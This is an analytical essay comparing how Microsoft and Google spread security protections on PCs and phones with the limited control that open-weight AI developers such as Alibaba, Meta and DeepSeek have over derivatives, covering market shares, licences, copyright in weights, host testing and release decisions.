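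One change did suppress file viruses, though nobody had designed it for that purpose. File viruses caused about half of all incidents in IBM's population at the start of the 1990s. From 1992 they declined sharply, while boot viruses kept rising. Jerusalem, one of the most common viruses in 1990, caused five incidents in 1994 and one in the first part of 1995.

During those years people were adding Windows 3.0 or 3.1 to MS-DOS. IBM's researchers infected test machines and found that Windows often could not start when a typical file virus was in memory. To get back to work, owners had to remove the virus by running a scanner, reinstalling everything or sending the machine for repair, even if they didn't know a virus was the cause. A typical boot virus let Windows start normally and kept copying itself to diskettes.

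The explanation fits the timing, and in 1994 the researchers used it to correctly predict that boot viruses would keep rising while file viruses fell. It is still an inference from laboratory tests and one population of business PCs, because nobody directly observed owners finding that Windows would not start.

If it is right, this is the best example from the period of a popular base spreading something like a protection. Windows acted on every infected machine that ran it, and its users had nothing to install or update. But the effect was crude, because it worked by making the computer fail, and it did not last. In 1995 a virus called Concept began infecting Word documents, and it spread easily under Windows.

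### Windows after 2001: defaults, updates and certification

Microsoft had memory protection and user permissions in Windows NT by 1993, but it sold that system mainly to businesses. Most home users didn't get these protections until Windows XP in October 2001. XP put them on almost every new PC, but its default settings undid much of their benefit. The accounts that people created during setup were administrators by default, so a malicious program usually ran with permission to change anything.

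XP's firewall had a similar history. XP came with a firewall, which blocks network connections the user's computer had not requested, but Microsoft initially left it turned off. In July 2003 Microsoft published a patch for a serious flaw in how Windows handled network requests. Less than four weeks later, a worm called Blaster began infecting machines without the patch. A worm spreads over a network by itself, so nobody had to insert a diskette or open a file. Blaster's victims had an update channel, a way for a supplier to change software people already have, but many of them had not used it.

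Microsoft finished Service Pack 2, a large free update to Windows XP, in August 2004. The update turned the firewall on by default and pressed users to let Windows install future patches automatically. PC makers installed it on new machines, and Microsoft sent it over the internet to existing XP machines. Companies worried that it would break their own software, and Microsoft gave them a way to delay it for about eight months. People who still used Windows 98 or Windows 2000 did not get the new firewall.

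Microsoft could not deliver every protection through an update. Secure Boot, which protects against modern versions of boot viruses, depends on the firmware, the built-in software that replaced the BIOS. The firmware checks that a program that starts the computer has a valid digital signature before running it. Manufacturers supply the firmware, so Microsoft needed their cooperation, which it got through hardware certification. From the launch of Windows 8 in October 2012, manufacturers that wanted the Windows logo on their PCs had to ship them with Secure Boot switched on.

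The requirement applied to new machines. People could upgrade older PCs to Windows 8 without Secure Boot, so the protection spread only as fast as they replaced their computers. Microsoft also had to maintain it by sending new certificates to PCs already in use, because the ones it had issued in 2011 began to expire in June 2026.

Microsoft took longer over the TPM, a security component that stores encryption keys where ordinary software cannot read them. From July 2016 it required manufacturers to include version 2.0 in new PCs that came with Windows 10. Windows 11, released in October 2021, required it for installation. By then manufacturers had been including the component in new PCs for five years, although some owners had to switch it on.

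The requirement improved security on the PCs that met it but left older ones with less protection than a looser standard would have. A PC without the right components could not officially move to Windows 11, and Microsoft ended ordinary support for Windows 10 in October 2025. Windows 11 had overtaken Windows 10 in worldwide use only that summer, nearly four years after its release. Many people therefore had to choose between buying another computer, bypassing the requirement, arranging extended support, or going without patches.

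### Android: open code and missing patches

Google publishes Android's core code under a licence that lets anyone modify it. Phone manufacturers adapt it to their own chips and add their own features, which is more freedom than Microsoft gave PC makers with MS-DOS. But this also means that security fixes go through more steps before they reach users. When Google fixes a flaw that affects phones already sold, the manufacturer usually has to fit the new code into its own version of Android, sometimes after waiting for the chip maker. It then tests the result on each model, and a mobile operator may want to test it again.

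*Security metrics for the Android ecosystem* (Thomas, Beresford and Rice, 2015) found that on average 87.7% of Android devices were exposed to at least one of eleven known critical flaws. The Register's *Slacker vendors' one-fix-a-year effort leaves 88% of Androids vulnerable* (2015) reported that the three Cambridge researchers had data from 20,400 devices, and that a new phone was likely to get about one update a year.

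They also gave each manufacturer a score out of ten, based on the share of its phones free of known critical flaws, the share running the newest version of Android, and the number of flaws the manufacturer had not fixed on any phone. Android as a whole scored 2.87. LG scored highest among manufacturers, at 3.97. Nexus phones, which carried Google's brand and got their updates from Google, scored 5.17.

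Like the virus surveys of the 1990s, this study is easy to misread. It shows how many phones attackers could have exploited, not how many they did, and some of the flaws were easier to exploit than others. It is still good evidence about patching, because a phone that remains open to a well-known critical flaw has not received the repair. Some flaws in Android's design took about five years to disappear from the phones in use.

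Patching became more regular after 2015, when Google began publishing security fixes every month, but manufacturers could still delay them. In 2018 the German firm Security Research Labs compared phones' software with the patches it was supposed to contain, and found that some manufacturers had left out fixes even though their phones displayed a recent patch date.

Google could not take back Android's open code, but manufacturers also wanted the Play Store and Google's other apps, which are not open source. To install them, a manufacturer must sign a licence with Google and show that its phones pass Google's compatibility tests. By 2018 Google's agreements also required manufacturers to provide security updates for popular new phones for at least two years, with at least four updates in the first year. Like Microsoft's contracts with PC makers, Google's licences also served its commercial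 interests. The European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion in 2018, partly because the licences tied the Play Store to Google's search and browser apps.

From 2012, Google also moved many Android functions into Google Play services, a component it updates through the Play Store without the manufacturer's help. This let it check apps for malicious code even on phones whose makers had stopped sending updates. With Android 10, in 2019, it began updating some parts of the operating system itself in the same way.

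Manufacturers still controlled the deepest code, such as the software that runs a phone's particular chips. The post *87% of Android devices insecure because manufacturers fail to provide security updates*, on the Cambridge researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, credits Google with reducing many of the risks and recommends installing apps only from Google's store because of the extra checks there. But it adds that "Google can only do so much", and that most devices were not getting the updates they needed from manufacturers.

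A manufacturer can also use Android's open code without licensing Google's apps. Most phones sold in China run Android without those apps, and new Huawei models sold elsewhere have also had to ship without them since US restrictions cut the company off from Google in 2019. These phones contain a great deal of Google's code but don't get Google's app checks or its separately updated components, so their owners depend on whatever the manufacturer provides instead.

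### Did market share spread the protections?

Microsoft dominated PC operating systems when it released both its failed scanner and its successful firewall, so market share alone cannot explain the difference between them. Android has an enormous share of the world's phones, yet in 2015 most Android phones lacked important security fixes. A popular platform spreads its weaknesses without further effort, but a protection spreads that way only if it works on every machine without anyone's help, as the incompatibility between Windows and file viruses did.

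An obvious objection to comparing these periods is that the internet may explain the whole difference. MS-DOS users faced viruses that spread by diskette, and few had an internet connection through which Microsoft could have sent a repair. XP users faced worms and had the connection. The internet may have made protections both more urgent and easier to deliver, in which case Microsoft's and Google's decisions mattered little.

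Differences within each period are easier to interpret, because the threats and the available technology were much the same. In the 1995 test, the IBM scanner with newer files did much better than IBM's other scanner. XP already had a firewall before August 2004, and the main change for an ordinary user that month was that Microsoft switched it on. In 2015, Nexus phones scored far higher than other Android phones, though both faced the same attackers on the same internet. LG had built several of the Nexus phones, so its factories can hardly account for the gap.

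All three comparisons suggest that it matters who can update a machine and what its settings are when it is sold. Each comparison has flaws, but the flaws are different. IBM may have put more work into the scanner it charged for. Service Pack 2 changed much besides the firewall. Google had only a few Nexus models to support, and people who chose one may have been more eager than most to install updates.

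The internet may also matter less to the MS-DOS case than it seems. PC viruses took months or years to become common, so a scanner that arrived by post every quarter would have been reasonably current. The IBM researchers thought that even old scanners could handle the common viruses. The bigger problem was that most people did not run a scanner. Fast updates became essential once worms like Blaster began exploiting flaws within weeks of the patch, and those worms spread over the same network that carried the updates.

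Market share mattered indirectly, because it gave the supplier bargaining power. PC makers accepted Secure Boot because they could not easily sell computers without Windows, and phone makers outside China accepted Google's conditions because their customers expected the Play Store. Manufacturers would have ignored the same certification rules from a supplier with a minor operating system.

Microsoft probably had enough of this power in the MS-DOS years to make PC makers install a virus scanner and switch it on, but it used its contracts to secure royalties instead. Its incentive to do more about security came later, when internet attacks began to damage Windows' reputation. In January 2002 Bill Gates told employees to fix security problems rather than add features when they had to choose, but the Windows firewall was still off by default when the Blaster worm struck nineteen months later.

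## Does any open-weight model hold the position MS-DOS held?

Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, comes closest to the position MS-DOS held. Developers adapt it more often than any other family, and in February 2026 it was the base of more than two thirds of new derivatives. But Qwen has been ahead for about two years at most, other companies lead among the largest models, and a developer can leave Qwen far more easily than a PC maker could leave MS-DOS.

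### Qwen's share of new derivatives

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. Lambert and Brand found derivatives using a Hugging Face tag that records each model's parent. They counted only derivatives that had more than five downloads and whose parent was on their list. They excluded copies that only convert a model to a format for personal computers.

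By this count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. The French company Mistral led before Meta, with 57% in December 2023.

The 69% probably overstates Qwen's usual share, because Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 that month and developers tend to adapt newly released models. Lambert and Brand put Qwen's share at 40% or more between May 2025 and March 2026, with Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma at about 10% each.

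The method also counts a hobbyist's experiment with six downloads as much as a model inside a popular product, and it omits models that companies fine-tune privately. Download counts can misrepresent use too, because a large company may download a model once and serve thousands of customers from that copy, while automated software tests download the same small model repeatedly. Lambert and Brand acknowledge these limits but argue that the other available data show the same trends.

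### Derivatives and tokens give different answers

The other data are more consistent about which country leads than about which company does. OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests to models from many developers. It measures use in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Among the leading open models there in January 2026, two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and the electronics company Xiaomi, had 31.1% and 27.2% of tokens. Meta had almost none, down from 37.4% a year earlier.

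Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of every company's squared market share. Squaring gives large companies extra weight, so a monopoly scores 1, while ten companies of equal size score 0.1. We know only a few of the shares, but they give a minimum for the index because the others can only add to it. For derivatives in February 2026, that minimum is 0.69² + 0.11², or about 0.49. For tokens, it is 0.311² + 0.272², or about 0.17.

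Including companies without a published share can only raise these totals. The upper figures below assume that as few companies as possible held the rest of each market. For tokens, they also assume that none of those companies had a larger share than Xiaomi, and in the 40% case that none had a larger share than Meta or Google.

| Market | Largest shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Operating systems sold to PC makers, 1993 | MS-DOS 79%, PC-DOS 13% | 0.64 |
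| New derivatives, February 2026 | Qwen 69%, Meta 11% | 0.49 to 0.53 |
| New derivatives, if Qwen has 40% | Qwen 40%, Meta 10%, Google 10% | 0.18 to 0.22 |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, January 2026 | DeepSeek 31.1%, Xiaomi 27.2% | 0.17 to 0.27 |

In its best month, Qwen came fairly close to MS-DOS. With a 40% share, it leads a market about as divided as OpenRouter's. Two equal companies would produce an index of about 0.49, and six would produce about 0.17.

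OpenRouter's figures may be misleading. Lambert and Brand had data only for the ten most-used open models each month, so a company whose customers are spread over many models, as Qwen's are, may look smaller than it is. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, considered using OpenRouter but decided against it, arguing that it offers a limited selection to a limited group of users and that its numbers favour models that customers can't easily get elsewhere. OpenRouter's customers have also chosen a service that makes switching models easy, so they may switch more than most companies do.

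Chinese models had about 70% of both new derivatives and tokens in early 2026. Nearly all the Chinese derivatives were built on Qwen, but the tokens were divided among several Chinese companies. That difference matters because MS-DOS had one owner, while DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Alibaba compete and none of them can decide what the others release.

All these shares also leave out closed models. The 1993 figures cover all operating systems sold to PC makers, whereas Qwen's 69% is a share of adapted open models only. Longpre and colleagues cite research in which closed models account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. Open models have gained ground since. *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, an article by 龙 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that open models handled nearly a third of the AI requests on the cloud platform Vercel in June 2026.

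### The companies that repackage models

Longpre and colleagues studied a longer period and a wider range of models, including image and speech models. Several of them work at Hugging Face, and they had its complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day. For most of their analysis, they also excluded models more than a year old, because outdated software keeps fetching old models that nobody really uses.

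The researchers found that downloads became less concentrated for several years and then more so. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of downloads. The image generator Stable Diffusion then attracted thousands of hobbyists, who published their own adaptations, and the share of downloads going to developers outside the top twenty rose from about 20% to more than half. Concentration rose again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen became popular. The researchers suggest that this may be a cycle, in which a new technology spreads downloads across many developers and the leaders of the next technology then concentrate them again.

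Even so, DeepSeek and Qwen together had only 14% of downloads of models released in the year to August 2025. The most popular account, with 16.4%, was lmstudio-community, which publishes compressed versions of other developers' models and trains no base models. Three such groups together had more than 22% of downloads. If we credit each download to whoever uploaded the file, the index for that year is only about 0.05.

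These repackagers stand between developers and users, much as PC makers stood between Microsoft and the public. But PC makers had to pay for a licence, while a repackager can usually publish compressed versions of Qwen, Gemma and gpt-oss in the same week without asking anyone. Hugging Face (2026) notes that intermediaries now influence much of what ordinary users can run. So a developer can have the most popular base model but little contact with its users.

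### Newer counts, to December 2026

Qwen's lead in downloads has grown since the period covered by the ATOM Report. In its August report, Hugging Face counted 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models since the start of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. The same report put Google at 418 million and Meta at 227 million (Fortune, 2026). Alibaba claimed over 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months.

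The gap in derivatives is narrower. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's totals of 151,448 for Qwen and 82,506 for Google. Unsloth, an account that publishes compressed models and versions ready for fine-tuning, ranked third, and Meta had about 58,000. These totals include derivatives from earlier years and seem to include the conversions that Lambert and Brand left out. Qwen was adding roughly 180 to 210 derivatives a day and had more than 170,000 by the end of November.

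A count from South Korea avoids the problem of old derivatives. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, reports on 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published between January and August 2026. The article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, but the figures come from Rockbridge Network Korea, a think tank in Seoul. Qwen was the base of 46.8% of the models, Gemma of 14.7% and Llama of 13.8%. Two Korean families, EXAONE and Kanana, had 9.3% and 2.7%. The index is between 0.27 and 0.29, well below the February peak, in a country where developers had local alternatives.

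The most recent estimate of download shares is from The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), an article that needs checking because AI models wrote it. It credits each download to the original base model, even if the user downloaded someone else's adaptation. On that basis, Qwen had 51% of language-model downloads in September 2026, up from 29% a year earlier, and Meta had 4.6%. The article also estimates that 38% of Qwen's downloads came from other accounts' copies. Its figures imply about 280 million downloads from Qwen's own account that month, which is close enough to the monthly average in Hugging Face's August report to make the estimate at least plausible.

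### Qwen leads among small models

Alibaba publishes models in many sizes, and the small ones account for much of its lead. In February 2026, six small Qwen 3 models had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models from six rival companies combined. Small models are cheap to run, so people download them far more often. Among models of known size, those with under 1 billion parameters had 83% of downloads and those with more than 100 billion had 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese article on Hugging Face's summer report.

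Lambert and Brand list the most-downloaded models in each size class as of May 2026. Four different companies come first somewhere.

| Parameters | Most-downloaded model | Company | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B | Alibaba | 108 million |
| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B | Alibaba | 206.8 million |
| 7–9 billion | Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 152.4 million |
| 10–50 billion | gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 68.3 million |
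| 50–100 billion | Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | 21.6 million |
| 100–250 billion | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 37.8 million |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 24.8 million |

In Lambert and Brand's list, among models with 100 to 250 billion parameters, gpt-oss-120b had more than twice as many downloads as the Qwen models in the top ten combined. This makes it hard to accept their claim that Qwen lacks a significant lead only among models above 250 billion parameters, where DeepSeek had 47% of downloads.

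The largest models deserve the most attention for hazardous capabilities because they are generally the most capable. The abilities that worry governments and rival labs tend to appear first in models like GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and no single model is the standard in that part of the market. A dangerous ability in a popular small Qwen model could still reach a great many computers.

Leadership among open-weight models changes often. Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 each solved 69% of the tasks in a software-engineering test, against 70% for Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's autumn report. Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 in August, and its 27-billion-parameter version gained likes on Hugging Face faster than any earlier model. Likes measure enthusiasm,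 however, and are weak evidence of what companies use a year later.

American companies have been trying to catch up. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had 2.44 million downloads by the end of November. NVIDIA and its rival chip maker AMD now publish more new models than any other American company, and many of these models are tuned to the companies' own hardware. Most American open models with more than 100 billion parameters released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted or converted from Chinese models.

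Meta largely gave up the position it had held in 2024. According to RedMonk, Meta followed Llama with a closed model, Muse Spark, which it called "not suitable for open sourcing". It has since released the weights of a smaller related model, Muse Glimmer, which had 1.25 million downloads by the end of November. Microsoft had good reason to keep selling MS-DOS as long as PC makers paid for it. Meta earned no comparable royalty from Llama, so being the standard was not enough to keep the company in the market.

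### Why it is easier to leave Qwen than MS-DOS

A company usually runs an open model with software that also runs competing models. vLLM, a popular open-source program, can load Qwen, Llama, DeepSeek and many others, and offers the same programming interface for all of them. To try a rival, the company loads a different file and repeats its tests. It will probably have to adjust some prompts, and the new model may fail in unfamiliar ways, but the company can keep the rest of its product.

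Many companies use several models at once. The Wallstreetcn article describes a report by the bank UBS on "model routing", in which a company sends simple tasks to cheap models and saves expensive ones for hard problems. Microsoft's per-processor licence made it costly for PC makers to mix operating systems in a similar way. Most open-weight models carry no royalty, so a developer who builds one product on Qwen and another on Gemma pays nothing extra for using both. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, can't discourage this by withdrawing a discount or keeping a prepaid balance.

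MS-DOS and open-weight models differ more deeply in what their users accumulate. Someone who bought MS-DOS in 1990 could use thousands of existing programs, most of which would still work after an upgrade. Someone who chooses Qwen as a base gets much less from its 170,000 derivatives, because most new products work without them. Fine-tuning doesn't carry over either, even from Qwen 3 to Qwen 3.8. A developer who upgrades has to train again anyway, and could switch to Gemma by training it on the same examples with roughly the same effort.

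Developers' shares of tokens on OpenRouter have sometimes changed very quickly. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January the model accounted for all of Xiaomi's 27.2% share. DeepSeek's two main models had 75.6% of tokens in June 2025, but seven months later the whole company had less than half that share. No competitor of MS-DOS gained customers nearly as fast as Xiaomi did.

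Downloads show newcomers succeeding too. Lambert and Brand compare each model with the tenth most-downloaded model in its size class at the same age. OpenAI, which had released no open language model for years, published gpt-oss in 2025. After one week, gpt-oss-120b had about 19 times as many downloads as that benchmark, and after six months about 20 times as many. DeepSeek's V3.2 stayed below the benchmark throughout the period they measured, so the good reputation DeepSeek had earned with R1 evidently didn't bring users along to V3.2.

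### What keeps developers with Qwen

Qwen's steady growth among people who fine-tune models may be partly due to its quality. But developers also invest in things that suit one model family better than another, so switching may not be as easy as it seems.

Fine-tuning involves many small choices, such as how to format the examples, how fast to change the weights and when to stop. A wrong choice can waste days of computing time. For a popular base model, other people have already published settings that work and fixed bugs in the tools. A small team may reasonably prefer such a model to a slightly better one that lacks this support. Each new user then adds to the support, which creates a network effect, though a weaker one than MS-DOS had.

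Qwen's range of sizes also helps. Qwen 3 came in 66 versions, so a developer can try an idea on a small one with a single graphics card and then repeat it on a larger one that takes input in much the same form. Moonshot and Z.ai have concentrated on very large models, which most developers can't afford to fine-tune. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* attributes Alibaba's success more to the breadth of the Qwen family than to any single version. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, quotes Hugging Face's judgment that Qwen is "embedded in the default workflow" of developers who are choosing a model.

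Llama offers some evidence that habits like these last. Meta has released few open models since April 2025, yet Llama still accounted for about 10% of new derivatives for most of the following year. Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024, was still the most-downloaded model of its size in May 2026. Some of those downloads surely come from automated tests and old scripts, but automated tests can't account for the new fine-tuned models.

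Competition among open-weight models most resembles the contest between MS-DOS and DR-DOS, because most of these models work with the same surrounding software, much as those two systems ran the same applications. But while Microsoft could defend its lead with contracts and Windows, Alibaba has to keep its lead by releasing models that developers want, in the sizes they want, before somebody else does.

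At the start of 2026, Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* that Qwen's advantage would take "year(s) to unwind". He has been right so far, and Qwen has remained the leading base model through several generations. Meta's lead also looked solid in the summer of 2024, shortly before Alibaba released Qwen 2.5. Eighteen months later, Meta had lost three quarters of its share of new derivatives. Qwen hasn't yet had a disappointing generation like Llama 4, so nobody knows how much of its lead would survive one.

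## What can a developer require of those who build on its weights?

A developer can attach conditions to its weights, much as Microsoft did to MS-DOS. But most developers require very little, and none appears to have gone to court over a safety condition. Developers have far more control before release, when they decide whether to publish a model. This counts against the control prediction, which is about their power over downstream companies.

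### What the licences ask for

The MIT licence lets anyone use, change, sell or pass on a work, as long as they keep the copyright notice and the licence text with it. DeepSeek publishes most of its weights under this licence, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Adapting one of these models to write malware doesn't breach the licence, though it may be illegal.

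Apache 2.0 is longer but hardly stricter. It covers patents, withholds the right to use the developer's trademarks, and requires people who pass on altered files to mark them as altered. It has no rule against harmful uses. It also describes its permission as irrevocable, so a developer that regrets a release can't withdraw the licence from people who have kept to it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found that permissive licences, chiefly these two, make up more than 60% of the licences people report for models on Hugging Face.

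Meta asked for much more with Llama. The September 2024 licence for Llama 3.2 incorporates an acceptable-use policy that forbids using the model for warfare, illegal weapons, malware or fraud, among many other things. It also forbids people to remove safety measures on purpose and requires them to tell their own users about known dangers. If someone breaks these rules, Meta can end their licence, and they must then delete the model.

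Under Llama's commercial terms, a company that already had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needs a separate licence from Meta. The rule therefore applies to Meta's largest rivals but not to a start-up that grows later. Anyone who distributes a model fine-tuned from Llama must begin its name with "Llama" and display the words "Built with Llama".

Llama's written safety terms are close to what the control prediction describes, but Meta can't see what people do with a downloaded copy. In 2024 researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army published a paper on a military chatbot they had built from an early Llama model. Meta said the use was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it couldn't take the model back and took no known legal action. Within days it announced that US defence agencies could use Llama. Meta could evidently grant exceptions to its policy,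 though it could do little about breaches.

Moonshot's July 2025 terms for Kimi K2 were purely commercial. They consisted of the MIT licence plus a requirement that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue prominently display the name "Kimi K2". Publicity can help to enforce a rule like this. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched a model without mentioning that it was built on Kimi K2.5. Users soon identified the base, Cursor acknowledged it, and Moonshot said that Cursor had access through an authorised arrangement with a host. Outsiders could check Cursor's model because it was offered to millions of people, but they have no comparable way to notice a private copy that someone uses for fraud.

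The largest Chinese models now come with stricter terms. RedMonk reports that Kimi K3 has a more restrictive licence than K2. Alibaba released the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under Apache 2.0 and the 2.4-trillion-parameter version under a licence that lets people see and use the weights but restricts commercial use. Restrictions on commercial use protect the developer's own sales. They are not evidence that either company has added safety conditions.

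Safety conditions have, if anything, become rarer. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 under a licence that banned certain uses and required anyone who passed the model on to impose the same bans. A month later it released R1 under the plain MIT licence, which it has mostly used since. Meta announced Muse Glimmer, its successor to the open Llama models, under Apache 2.0.

Competition probably explains much of this. A company that wants to use a model with an unusual licence has to pay lawyers to read the licence and then track its conditions. If a similar model comes with the MIT licence, the company can avoid this by switching, which costs fairly little. PC makers accepted far worse terms from Microsoft because their customers needed MS-DOS or something almost identical to it.

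### Does copyright cover weights?

A copyright licence has force because copying without permission is illegal. The owner gives permission on certain conditions, and a person who breaks them can lose it. RedMonk points out that the law has not settled whether copyright applies to model weights. If it doesn't, licences that depend on copyright don't work for weights.

The case against copyright in model weights is that copyright in the United States and many other countries requires original expression by a human author, and nobody chooses the individual numbers in a set of weights. A training program adjusts billions of them automatically until the model predicts its data well. The cost of training doesn't help the developer's case, because the US Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) that hard work alone does not earn copyright.

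A court might still find weights creative enough for copyright, because people choose the data, design the model and decide how to train it. Photographs can be copyrighted even though the photographer doesn't set each point of light. Developers can also point to *Apple v. Franklin*, a 1983 appeals court decision that copyright covered Apple's operating system even as machine code, which few people can read. That decision helped software companies like Microsoft, but it fits weights less well because machine code is translated from instructions that a programmer wrote, and weights aren't.

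Meta has acted as though it owns copyright in weights. When the first LLaMA weights leaked in March 2023, Meta sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, about a tool that downloaded them. The weights kept circulating elsewhere, but GitHub took the tool down, so no court had to consider the claim.

A licence can also work as a contract, which doesn't depend on copyright. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Meta has a good argument against someone who filled in its download form, and a much weaker one against someone who got the file from a friend. Courts also usually remedy a broken contract by compensating the other side for its financial loss. If a criminal uses Llama to defraud pensioners, the pensioners lose money, and Meta might struggle to show that it lost anything.

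Uncertainty about whether copyright covers model weights matters most for restrictive licences. If a court ruled that it doesn't, someone with an MIT-licensed model could carry on as before, since the licence already allowed nearly everything, but Llama's ban on malware would lose its best legal support.

The Linux Foundation wrote OpenMDW to suit models better than software licences do. RedMonk says it already covers 19 NVIDIA models and some from IBM and others. In August 2026 the foundation submitted version 1.1 to the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences. Objections to some of its definitions could still prevent approval. OpenMDW is also permissive. It could make users more certain of their rights, but it wouldn't give developers a new way to restrict harmful uses.

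### Licences change as people adapt models

A clear and enforceable licence still has to reach the people it is meant to bind. Laufer and colleagues studied whether licences do so in a snapshot of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They drew family trees from the tags that record each model's parent. One of IBM's Granite 3.1 models, for example, had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its 18 direct children, 13 were compressed versions and five were fine-tuned.

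They then looked at how licence tags changed from parent to child, and worked out the order of licences that best fitted the direction of those changes. The changes ran overwhelmingly from restrictive or commercial licences towards permissive ones and towards copyleft ones, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Models with the Llama 3 licence, for instance, tended to be ancestors of models with Apache 2.0. If people switched licences at random, they would go from Apache to Llama's licence about as often as from Llama's to Apache.

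Laufer and colleagues add that a derived model's new licence sometimes departs from the parent model's terms. They suggest that developers' preference for open source outweighs the pressure to comply.

A change of licence isn't always a breach. Apache 2.0 expressly allows people to put their own modifications under different terms, and the MIT licence is looser still. Replacing Llama's licence with Apache is harder to defend, because Meta requires anyone who passes on a Llama model to include the original agreement. The tags don't record why people changed the licence. Some may have objected to Meta's terms, and others may have picked a familiar name from a menu without thinking.

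Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes a Llama model and labels it Apache 2.0, and a small company then builds a product on it. The company sees the wrong terms and may never learn that Meta has an acceptable-use policy. The hobbyist had no power to waive Meta's rights, so Meta could in principle still sue the company for infringement, but only if copyright covers weights. If it doesn't, Meta is left with a contract claim against the hobbyist, who may be known only by a username.

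Safety warnings can get lost in the same way. A developer usually puts them in the model card, a document that describes what a model is for and where it fails. Only 67% of the models in the snapshot had a card, and the researchers found that cards became shorter and relied more on templates as people adapted models. Microsoft avoided this problem because it negotiated with each PC maker.

### How a developer's position compares with Microsoft's

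Some of Microsoft's powers have a weak counterpart among open-weight developers, and others have none.

| Control | Microsoft with MS-DOS | Developer of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Royalty | PC makers paid, from 1988 sometimes even for machines without MS-DOS | Usually none, though some licences restrict large commercial users |
| Closed code | Yes | No, anyone can alter the weights, but the training data usually stays private |
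| New versions | Microsoft could charge for them and change the terms | The developer can change the terms, but users can keep the old version or switch |
| Update channel | None for PCs already sold | None for downloaded copies |
| Certification | Little, until Windows | Voluntary tests of hosts |
| Brand | Weak at first, when many PC makers used their own names | Naming rules in a few licences |

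Microsoft's control came mostly from the items in the first three rows, especially the royalty. A company that ignores Alibaba's wishes about Qwen usually owes Alibaba no royalty and already has the weights.

Control over new versions may give a developer little extra leverage. Only Alibaba can make the next Qwen, and it could require every user to keep a safety filter switched on. But a company that disliked the requirement could stay with the current Qwen or move to Gemma, so the rule would work best on companies that already wanted a filter.

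Moonshot's tests of hosts come closest to certification. Small differences in how hosts run a Kimi model can make the model less reliable. In September 2025 Moonshot began publishing comparisons of hosts. It sent the same requests to each host and to its own service, then checked whether the host's copy called outside tools, such as a search engine, in the same cases as Moonshot's and formatted those calls correctly. Moonshot later added tests of mathematics, image understanding and programming.

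All of these tests measure accuracy, so a host could do well with no safety filter, while one with an overcautious filter might lose marks for blocking legitimate requests. Moonshot's motive was practical, because customers who got bad answers from a host tended to blame Kimi. A host that does badly faces only embarrassment, whereas phone makers that failed Google's tests couldn't get the Play Store.

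Moonshot could still send hosts a few hundred dangerous requests and publish how many each refused. That would cost little, and business customers might take the results into account. The test would not cover people who run the weights themselves.

### Deciding whether to publish

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, it has as much control over them as the owner of a closed model has over its own. It can decline to release them, delay the release, publish only a smaller version, or try to remove a dangerous ability first.

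Developers have used most of these options, for mixed reasons. OpenAI withheld the full weights of GPT-2 in 2019, citing fears of spam and offensive output, and released them nine months later. RedMonk attributes most early delays to safety reviews and most recent ones to commercial motives. Chinese companies typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after they announce a model, while American companies often take 100 days or more, if they publish at all. Meta never released the weights of Behemoth, its largest Llama model.

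Delaying the release of a model's weights can improve safety even if the developer has a commercial reason for the delay. While the model runs only on the developer's servers, the company can watch how people misuse it. If the company finds a serious problem, it can retrain the model or switch it off before anyone else has a copy.

*DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (观察者网, 2026) reports that the Chinese companies Alibaba and Tencent also announced recently that they would reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, because of the risks of releasing weights. If a developer removes this ability and the removal lasts, every derivative starts without it, and the licence doesn't have to forbid cyberattacks.

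However, a developer's decision covers only its own model. Microsoft could have kept a feature away from most of the PC market by leaving it out of MS-DOS. But if Alibaba holds back a model that is good at cyberattacks and Z.ai publishes a similar one the next week, Alibaba's decision delays public access to such a model by only a week.

### DeepSeek's release policy

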